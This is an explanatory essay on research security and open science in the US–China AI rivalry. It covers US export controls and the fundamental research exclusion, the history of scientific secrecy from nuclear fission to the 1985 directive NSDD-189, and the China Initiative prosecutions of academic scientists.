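# Research Security and Open Science in the US–China AI Rivalry

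## Open research and the legal means of restricting it

Research security is the set of measures a state takes to keep foreign states from misusing, taking or steering its research. Open science is the practice of publishing methods, data and results so that anyone can read, test and build on them. Most countries with large research systems want both. The two conflict in artificial intelligence because the United States and China lead the field, regard each other as military rivals, and have trained, hired and published with each other's scientists for decades. Much AI research is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. For example, an army can also use a technique that lowers the cost of training a language model.

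Scientists publish partly out of self-interest. A dated paper establishes who found something first, and that credit leads to jobs, promotions and grants. Publication also puts a result in front of people with a motive to find mistakes in it. This matters a good deal in machine learning, where an apparent improvement can come from a lucky run or from test questions accidentally included in the training data, and where outsiders often discover this only by running the code. Other researchers and companies can also reuse published work. AI companies in both countries have built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, since Google researchers published it in 2017.

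States that want to withhold knowledge are usually worried about losing ground to a rival, which can read a paper and get the result without running the failed experiments behind it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary who steals model weights, the core of a trained AI system, could erase years of technological advantage, though it does not measure the loss. Another worry is misuse by anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publicly releasing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then obtain it and nobody could take it back. The two worries call for different laws, since a rule that keeps something from China can still allow sharing with Canada, but keeping it from terrorists means not publishing it at all.

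### What can leak from AI research

A paper describes an idea and the evidence for it, often in enough detail for a skilled group to repeat the work. Code supplies the details that the paper leaves out. Training data (the text, images or recordings from which a model learns) is easy to copy, and much of its value comes from the work of choosing and cleaning it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers let anyone download the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, while others guard the weights closely.

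*Superintelligence Strategy* treats weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in AI, and the two leak differently. Weights are stored in large files, so stealing them is a definite event in which someone copies those files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although it notes other security breaches at leading AI companies. This offers little reassurance, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it.

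Research ideas that companies keep private are often called algorithmic secrets. They can let a holder train a powerful model with fewer resources, and people can share them in conversations that no network monitor will record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. Tacit knowledge is even harder to contain. People gain it by doing the work, and papers do not fully convey it. For example, an experienced researcher may have a sense of when a large training run is going wrong. This knowledge spreads when people change jobs or return to their home countries.

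### Five legal means of restriction

Governments have five main legal ways to keep such knowledge from a rival, and in US law each binds a different set of people.

A government classifies information by legally marking it as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the conditions. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with designated or delegated authority may classify something for the first time. The government must own the information, control it or have commissioned it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.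 Classification therefore mostly binds government staff, contractors and some grantees. It ordinarily does not cover an AI discovery that a company funds itself, but if the company applies for a patent, the government can use a separate power, the invention secrecy order, to restrict disclosure.

Export controls apply much more broadly. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, cover dual-use goods, software and technology, and they apply to companies, universities and individuals. The bureau's guide for universities lists the maximum criminal penalty as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

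Conditions on grants bind only those who take the money. A funding agency can require researchers to disclose their foreign ties, and it can refuse to pay for work with particular partners. Breaking these conditions can cost more than the grant. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), cites the False Claims Act, under which a whistleblower may sue on the government's behalf.

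Trade-secret law protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner, usually a company, decides what to protect. The law binds employees, business partners and anyone who obtains the secret by improper means, but a competitor may still discover the same thing independently. Stealing a trade secret with the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government is economic espionage, a more serious crime than ordinary trade-secret theft.

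Governments can use visa and travel controls to refuse entry to foreign researchers or restrict the departure of their own, as China does with some of its AI specialists. Because these controls apply to people, they are the most direct way to restrict the spread of tacit knowledge. They are also imprecise, because officials have to guess at a person's future conduct from an affiliation or field of study.

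### Deemed exports and the exclusion for fundamental research

Under US regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. The rule therefore does not cover a Chinese-born professor with a green card, but it may cover a Chinese student on a visa. A conversation, an email or a look at a machine counts as a release if it actually reveals the technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which set the present definitions, possible access does not count as a release, so nothing has been released to a student who could open a folder of controlled files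 but never does.

Whether a release needs a license depends partly on Commerce's control list, which describes items by their technical characteristics. Anything subject to the regulations but not on the list falls into a residual category, EAR99. People can usually share EAR99 items freely, but guidance in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* warns that the destination, recipient or intended use may still trigger a license requirement. In January 2025, the weights of the most advanced AI models got their own entry on the list. That May, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Commerce formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim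 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Most university research is never checked against the control list, because the regulations exclude fundamental research. They define it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that arise from such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, are not subject to the regulations. The regulations also exclude published material and the content of ordinary catalog courses, so a professor may teach the design of very fast chips to a class of foreign students without a license. During the revision that led to the 2016 rule, one commenter called publication by internet posting a loophole, since the site might be obscure and the posting brief. The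 Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless confirmed that technology published this way is not subject to the regulations.

The fundamental research exclusion depends on the freedom to publish, so a contract can rule it out before there are any results. A sponsor may review a draft to protect patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, or to check that the paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. But according to guidance from the University of California, the research no longer qualifies if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results. A clause that forbids foreign participants also disqualifies the research. UT Martin, a campus of the University of Tennessee, warns its staff that an unwritten side deal between a professor and a sponsor may have the same effect and expose both the professor and the institution to penalties.

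Results that lose the exclusion qualify again once every restriction on publishing them has expired or the sponsor has lifted it. The exclusion never covers a project's inputs, so controlled equipment and a vendor's proprietary code stay under control even in a laboratory that publishes all its findings.

### One method in a university and in a company

Suppose a university group with a federal grant finds a way to train language models with half the computing power. One member is a doctoral student from China on a student visa. A company that funds its own research finds the same method, and its team includes an engineer from China on a work visa.

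If a university group intends to publish its research, a Chinese student in the group can read the code, run the experiments and discuss the results without an export license. The group can also send a draft to a co-author in Beijing, because the export regulations treat this as publication if the authors intend to make the work public. But if a chip maker has lent the group controlled technical documents, showing them to the student is a deemed export to China and may require a license.

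The company keeps its method secret, which is enough to bring it under the regulations, so explaining it to the engineer is a deemed export. If the method matches no entry on the control list, the company will usually need no license, and the two newcomers are equally free to work. However, the government can later restrict the company's method by adding an entry for such methods or by sending an order to a single company. A new entry would not cover the university's method once the paper was published. The government sent an order of the second kind to Anthropic in June 2026, barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two AI models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had lifted the restriction by July 1, MLex (2026) reported.

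The same rules apply to universities and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that fundamental research can take place in industry, so if the company decides to publish, its engineer is in the same legal position as the student. If the university group lets a sponsor veto publication in exchange for funding, the student's access to the results becomes a deemed export.

The government could classify the university's method only through the grant. A grantee who believes that a result needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. To classify the result, the agency would have to show either that the work was not basic research or that it was clearly related to national security. The company has no duty to protect or submit work that it paid for itself. The grant's other terms do not apply to the company either, but the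 professor may have to disclose foreign appointments, and the agency may refuse to fund work with a particular Chinese university even where export rules would permit it.

Trade secret law reverses the positions of the student and the engineer. The student can lawfully take a published method home to Shanghai because it is no longer secret. An engineer who takes the company's secret method there risks a lawsuit, and prosecution for economic espionage if the aim is to benefit the Chinese government. Both will also leave with a better feel for training models, which a court would struggle to separate from the secret itself. Only visa screening treats the two much alike, since a refusal would have kept either of them from joining the work before there was any method to protect.

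### Pressure on the exclusion

The wording of the exclusion has not changed. In March 2026, Mayer Brown still quoted the 2016 definition and described NSDD-189, the 1985 presidential directive behind it, as current policy. But the firm also saw signs, most of them concerning money, that the government was narrowing its long-standing approach.

In January 2026 a memo from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, stopped fundamental research awards to companies on the department's list of Chinese military companies. The memo also barred funds for entities with a documented history of intellectual property theft, the American Institute of Physics reported. It ordered yearly spot checks of every fundamental research award that carries security measures and of at least a quarter of the rest. The department later told 30 universities to audit their ties to listed foreign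 entities, report by August 31 and end the problematic partnerships, or lose eligibility for future federal research funding. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *New U.S. Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews for Universities* that a laboratory can satisfy export controls because its work is fundamental research and still fall short of the department's separate requirements.

Some members of Congress want tighter restrictions. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, a bill from September 2025, would deny federal money for fundamental research done with any Chinese university that does work in support of national defense, or with other listed entities. Another proposal, which Congress left out of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for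 designated foreign entities.

These measures make it harder for a professor to do what the export rules allow, though they do not turn a conversation with a student into a deemed export. The Commerce Department also has more room to act than some academics have assumed. A commenter on the draft of the 2016 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. The bureau replied in the final rule that this was incorrect, and that it can also control unclassified technology when the research falls outside the exclusion.

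## How scientific secrecy was argued over from 1939 to 1985

The policy of keeping fundamental research open unless the government classifies it dates from 1985. By then American scientists and officials had argued about secrecy for more than four decades and tried several other arrangements, the first of which physicists ran themselves.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee without a university post, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the process might sustain itself and power a bomb. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear laboratory in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals. He promised to cable if they reached a decision.

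Joliot did not answer, and in March his team announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back the Columbia papers for the time being. On March 31 one of Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Joliot replied within about a week that he favored publishing.

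Later that month he gave his reasons in a letter to Szilard. He agreed with a pact in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He also noted that the press was already describing how much energy fission might release. He said these were his only reasons, but Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found others in the French team's later recollections. The researchers doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if rivals published first.

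The Columbia group then published too. On April 22 *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both began official research.

Szilard continued trying to keep fission research out of print. In 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back one that pointed to the element later named plutonium. When he asked a government committee for help, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. That June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which would clear the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. Within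 weeks, sensitive American work on fission was no longer being published.

The most valuable secret was Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and he had found that carbon absorbs almost none. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Columbia's senior physicist sided with Szilard. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is probably the best evidence from the period that secrecy delayed a rival, although the delay depended on a German mistake that nobody in New York could have foreseen. The secrecy also left the British, who were allies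 by the end of 1941, believing that carbon was a poor choice.

Breit's system worked because few laboratories could do the experiments and because nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal, the *Physical Review*. The fall of France also increased support for the plan. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis." The system still depended on authors recognizing what was sensitive. Just as Breit was setting it up, two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium, because they had not connected their work with fission. Secrecy also denied younger physicists the credit they needed for their careers. Szilard proposed paying them extra, and Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates.

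### Restricted Data

After the war Congress put nuclear secrecy into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it while opening civilian nuclear power to private companies. The 1954 act, as Judge Robert Warren quoted it in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium, for example), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

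People often call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, and stays secret until an official acts to make it public. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home, without government money or access to any secret document, would have produced Restricted Data. Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that something is secret.

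The government could enforce this partly because it controlled the materials. The 1946 act made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and most people who knew anything important worked at its sites or on its contracts. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the wartime project. The act also ended most nuclear sharing with Britain, which then had to develop a bomb on its own, although its scientists had helped build the first ones.

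### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended secrecy to private inventors in any field. If the head of a defense agency believes that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security," the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Congress had authorized such orders in wartime since 1917. The 1951 act let them last until six months after the end of the national emergency President Truman had declared over Korea. Nobody ended the emergency, so many orders remained in force until 1979 without review.

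The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), counted 6,149 secrecy orders on inventions in force at the end of 1958 and 4,109 at the start of 1978. It found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had a right to compensation, but since 1945 they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand orders.

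One of the committee's examples shows how the costs could grow. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for a military aircraft. The tiles were also classified, so by 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. The Air Force expected to spend about $650,000 melting down what had accumulated at various sites, and the furnace would have become classified as well. The Air Force declassified the tiles instead. The secrecy order stayed in place until 1975, even though Conductron had told the Air Force about possible commercial uses.

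The government did not publish the evidence needed to determine whether these orders held back the Soviet Union. An order requires a patent application, so an inventor who publishes first gives up some legal protection but leaves the government with nothing to keep secret.

### The *Progressive* case

In March 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editor said the article would show the futility of nuclear secrecy. The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information. The government replied that some of his material had never appeared in print, and that the way he had combined ideas was itself dangerous.

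Warren granted a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first prior restraint of its kind in American history. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and he noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also requires a large industrial base and many skilled people. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

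Scientists on the magazine's side argued in affidavits, reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that the underlying idea took up eleven lines of the manuscript and that competent researchers in the United States or abroad could work it out from public documents and general physics. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in the November issue, as Today in Civil Liberties History recounts in *The Secret That Exploded*.

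The injunction therefore delayed Morland's article by about eight months and gave it far more publicity than the magazine could have generated alone. It also gave the government more secrets to protect, because some of the material its lawyers had filed under seal was more sensitive than the article, as they said when they asked the court to lift the injunction, according to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" information is compatible with the First Amendment. If Warren was right about the industry a bomb requires, factories and fissile material were a greater obstacle to other countries than the missing eleven lines.

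### Cryptography, 1977–1982

Codes need no such factories. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a second, private key can read it. This would let strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to put the idea into use. The work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agency feared foreign governments would adopt stronger codes or notice weaknesses in their own.

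That summer the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at a planned symposium might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities would have to stand behind them legally, and the government took no action.

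In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by a group of Seattle inventors. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he disclosed his invention. The government withdrew both orders within months, after a public outcry. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself, because his advisers disagreed and he preferred to err on the side of security.

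The NSA also tried to influence cryptographic research through its funding. In 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder of basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive for research. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund part of his proposal. Inman said that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself, but according to Wallerstein, the NSA had also concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. Adleman refused to take NSA money. The foundation eventually gave him the grant, on condition that he give it up to 60 days to review any results that might need classification before he published them.

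Inman wanted clearer powers. In a 1979 speech, which the House Committee on Government Operations quoted at length, he said any limits on publication within the United States should cover only a central core of critical information. He also said the government should have to prove its case, a court should review each restriction, and anyone who lost money should be compensated. The committee was unconvinced and found no law that gave the NSA authority over cryptographic research. It warned that private ideas about codes might become "born classified" by regulation or agreement if Congress did not act.

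As a compromise, a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed a voluntary system and rejected compulsory review. Authors would send manuscripts to the agency when they submitted them to journals, but neither they nor publishers had to take part or accept its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he expected a voluntary system to become compulsory. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein thought this was workable only because the field was small, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and because a single agency understood the subject. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough might still be published.

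*Scientific American* described MIT's public-key encryption method in August 1977, and the method's inventors published the full paper in February 1978, well before voluntary review began. Davida told Congress in 1980 that with cheap microprocessors, an abstract procedure could become a working machine almost overnight. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found public-key methods by the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but American researchers found them independently within a few years. Inman said in 1980 that none of the public ideas he had seen were new to the government.

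He also said that members of the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country lost vital information because of publication, but he could not describe them in public. The benefits of secrecy in this field are therefore harder to judge from outside than the harms. Businesses that sent data electronically needed strong codes, and Wallerstein pointed out that excessive secrecy could harm national security by leaving them open to fraud and foreign sabotage.

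### Withdrawn papers and the Corson panel

Around 1980 officials began applying export controls to scientific meetings. The largest incident came in August 1982, at a San Diego conference on laser communications and infrared optics. According to *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983), a report in *Physics Today*, the Commerce Department sent a telegram the night before the conference opened, warning that some talks might violate export rules. The next morning Defense Department representatives called speakers to a hotel room and asked who had paid for their work and whether they had clearance. One engineer said nobody told him to withdraw, but the penalties frightened him into doing so.

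Participants withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers, by the magazine's count. Another press report, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (1982), gave the figure as more than 90 of about 500. Within months, many of the papers seemed likely to be cleared after all, which suggests that much of the material was not very sensitive. At a meeting in New Orleans the following February, speakers canceled a session on military uses of optical fibers after the Army labeled one paper sensitive. In the exhibition hall nearby, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fiber-optic system that could guide anti-tank missiles.

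By then the National Academies had studied the problem. Talks with the Defense Department in March 1982 had led them to set up a 19-member panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel included a former NSA director and a former under secretary of defense, and it received secret intelligence briefings. Its instructions suggested artificial intelligence as a field it might examine. The panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that fall.

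The panel found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, some of it directly useful to the military, and that Moscow had given intelligence assignments to some exchange visitors. But it attributed very little of the loss to universities or open scientific communication. Outsiders could not check this finding because part of the evidence was classified, although a panel with so many former officials had no obvious reason to play down the threat. The panel was more concerned about know-how visitors gained by working on American projects for long periods. It also doubted that controls could protect information for long, because Moscow had many other ways to get it.

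The panel recommended leaving almost all university research unrestricted and considering classification for government-supported work that would clearly lead to military products soon. It left a small gray area between the two, defined by four tests. For research in that area, a contract could bar citizens of designated countries from the project and give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a paper, but the agency could not forbid publication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy because it believed controls would slow American research and the training of scientists. It said little about China, but it noted a contradiction in the US government's helping China modernize its industry while restricting what Chinese students could do at American universities.

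### National Security Decision Directive 189

The government took three years to settle its position. After San Diego, the Defense Department asked researchers it funded to submit papers before publication, for comment but not approval. In early 1983 an interagency group met up to three times a week and wrote seven drafts of a policy, but could not agree on any of them. On September 21, 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It cited the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks, but warned that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry.

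The export regulations' definition of fundamental research goes back to this directive, which distinguishes such research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." If national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, classification is the means of control. Agencies must decide whether to classify before they award a grant or contract, and review their awards periodically. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of such research if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

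On paper, the directive was more liberal than the Corson panel's advice because it left out the gray area. But it made a wide exception for statutes, so export control law, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act all kept whatever force they had. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this kind of reservation a loophole and identified it in both the directive and the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

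The directive is also an instruction from a president to federal agencies, so a later president can replace it without asking Congress. It does not protect company-funded research, and it leaves agencies free to choose whom they fund.

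## The China Initiative and the scientists it affected, 2018 to 2026

The 1985 directive limited the government's power to restrict unclassified research results, but it did not stop agencies from asking researchers about jobs and income abroad. In 2018 the Justice Department began prosecuting scientists over their answers.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, which created no new crimes, on November 1, 2018. A group of senior officials, including an FBI executive and five U.S. attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors of their districts), would give priority to trade-secret theft and economic espionage that benefited China. Sessions said the threat extended beyond defense and intelligence targets to "universities and research institutions" (quoted in Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial by the editor of the *Science* journals). The Justice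 Department also wanted a strategy for "non-traditional collectors," people who were not intelligence officers, such as laboratory researchers, but whom China might recruit to pass on technology.

Over time the cases moved away from espionage, as the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* (2022) noted. Many later cases concerned Chinese talent programs, such as Thousand Talents, which offer scientists abroad salaries and laboratories in China. Joining one was generally legal, but researchers with federal grants often had to report it. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reported the Justice Department's argument that hiding such ties was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything.

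### The record of prosecutions

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. In December 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, compiled from the department's web pages, court records and interviews. About a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. None of the cases announced in 2018 concerned "research integrity," which mostly meant undisclosed foreign ties, but about half of those announced in 2020 did. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly because some cases were still open and many defendants, including alleged hackers, were in China and unlikely ever to face trial.

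A department spokesman gave much smaller numbers: nine economic espionage prosecutions, seven trade-secret cases and 12 matters involving fraud on universities or grant-making bodies. The reporters' total also included hacking, smuggling, export violations and visa fraud. After the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its online list, including some whose prosecutions had failed, and added a few others. A count based on the later list would therefore show a better record.

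*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. The first figure needs care, because the *MIT Technology Review* article, one of the paper's sources, gives 150 as the total for defendants of every kind. The number of academics charged is a better measure of what happened in universities. The following table gives the outcomes for six of them.

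| Scientist | Charges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Three counts of wire fraud, three of false statements | The jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted him of all six in September 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding Chinese ties from a funder, and related charges | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Six counts of false statements and tax offenses | A jury convicted him of all six in December 2021 |
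| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Seven counts of wire fraud, three of false statements | Prosecutors dropped two, the jury rejected four, the trial judge overturned three and an appeals court the last |
| Simon Ang, University of Arkansas | 59 counts | He pleaded guilty to one, a false statement to the FBI, and prosecutors dropped 58 |
| Qing Wang, Cleveland Clinic | Hiding Chinese funding | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021 |

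### Four cases

Hu, a nanotechnologist, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. FBI agents began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and secret membership in Thousand Talents. They confirmed neither suspicion but found that he worked part-time for Beijing University of Technology, which paid him about $4,700 a month and expected at least two months of work a year. Hu had left the job off his university's disclosure forms. He also had NASA funding, and Congress forbids NASA to spend funds on collaboration with "China or any Chinese-owned company." Prosecutors said he had tricked NASA into breaking that rule.

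Judge Thomas Varlan of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee (2021) found no proof that Hu knew the rule covered universities. NASA had issued guidance that it did, but the contracts did not mention universities, and a letter from Hu's university suggested that its faculty were exempt. Hu had also volunteered letters about his Chinese collaborations while preparing a proposal for NASA funding, which suggests he was not trying to hide them. Hu, a Canadian citizen, could not renew his work permit after his arrest, and the university fired him before Varlan acquitted him.

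Chen, a mechanical engineer, was a much more prominent defendant. In January 2021 the Department of Justice accused him of failing to tell the Energy Department, which funded some of his research, about his advisory roles for the Chinese government. It also alleged that he had received about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT stood by him and said the Shenzhen money supported a collaboration between the two universities. A year later the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts said in its *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* that it could no longer prove its case, citing new information about whether the alleged omissions mattered to the grant review. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had scattered.

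Tao's case also began with an espionage tip. A visiting scholar, angry about credit for a paper, demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him as a "tech spy." When he ignored her, she went to the FBI. Agents found no espionage, according to Judge Nancy Moritz's opinion for a divided appeals court panel (*United States of America v. Feng Tao*, 2024), but they learned that Tao, a chemist, had been dealing with Fuzhou University in China about a full-time professorship.

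The evidence that Tao concealed this was much stronger than the evidence against Hu. Tao told one colleague that keeping quiet would be a problem if anyone looked into it, and told another that the offer came from a German university. He recruited researchers for a laboratory in Fuzhou. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of his annual university form blank, and from December until his arrest in August 2019 he spent most of his time in China. The government never showed directly that he and Fuzhou University had completed a contract.

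The appeals court reversed his last conviction in July 2024 because it saw no decision that his false answer on that form could have influenced. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had already approved his grants when he submitted the form, and he had no other proposals pending. The dissenting judge thought it was enough that agencies would want such information when awarding grants.

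Tao has not regained his old job. He sued the university in 2025, and in January 2026 a judge ruled that the university must face his discrimination claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Professor Advances Claims Over ‘China Initiative’ Ouster* (2026). He filed a second suit in July, alleging that the university had retaliated against him and had sent his case to a review board of untenured faculty. By then he had accepted a non-tenured post in Arizona, according to KMUW's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026).

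The evidence was different in the case of Lieber, a leading nanoscientist who is not of Chinese origin. He was convicted of lying to investigators about his paid work for Wuhan University of Technology and Thousand Talents, and of hiding the income from the tax authorities. Fox News reported that he spent two days in prison and six months under house arrest. Thorp thought Lieber deserved the conviction but saw no evidence that he had passed secrets to China, and doubted that a scientist who published so much had many secrets.

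Lieber, who was convicted of hiding a part-time arrangement with China, now works there full-time. In April 2025 he became a professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, according to Times Higher Education's *US academic convicted over China ties joins Tsinghua University*. He also runs a state-funded laboratory in the city that develops brain-computer interfaces. The academy that houses it has a 2026 budget of about $153 million, all from Shenzhen's government, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). John Donoghue, a neuroscientist at Brown University, told Reuters that China's support for monkey research would attract scientists in the field, because such research is hard to fund and get approved in the United States.

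### Undisclosed ties and the law of fraud

Wire fraud, the most serious charge against Hu and Tao, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Hu's lawyers argued that NASA had lost nothing because it received the research it paid for. A NASA investigator agreed at trial that the agency got what it thought it had bargained for.

Varlan accepted the argument and used another court's example of a man who wants change for a dollar and tells his neighbor that his child is ill so that she will hurry over. He has lied to her, but he defrauds her only if the dollar is counterfeit. Varlan compared Hu's alleged deception to another of that court's examples, a seller who pretends to be the buyer's long-lost cousin, because the job in Beijing changed neither the price nor the characteristics of the research. The government replied that NASA had also bargained for a researcher who would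 not put it in breach of the China rule.

The Supreme Court has since weakened Varlan's reasoning. In *Kousisis v. United States*, decided in May 2025, a contractor had won painting work on public projects in Philadelphia by lying about its use of a disadvantaged supplier. The painting was satisfactory, but the court unanimously upheld the fraud convictions. It held that deceiving someone into paying can be fraud even if they get their money's worth, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that a babysitter who hid a criminal record but looked after the children well would now be guilty of fraud.

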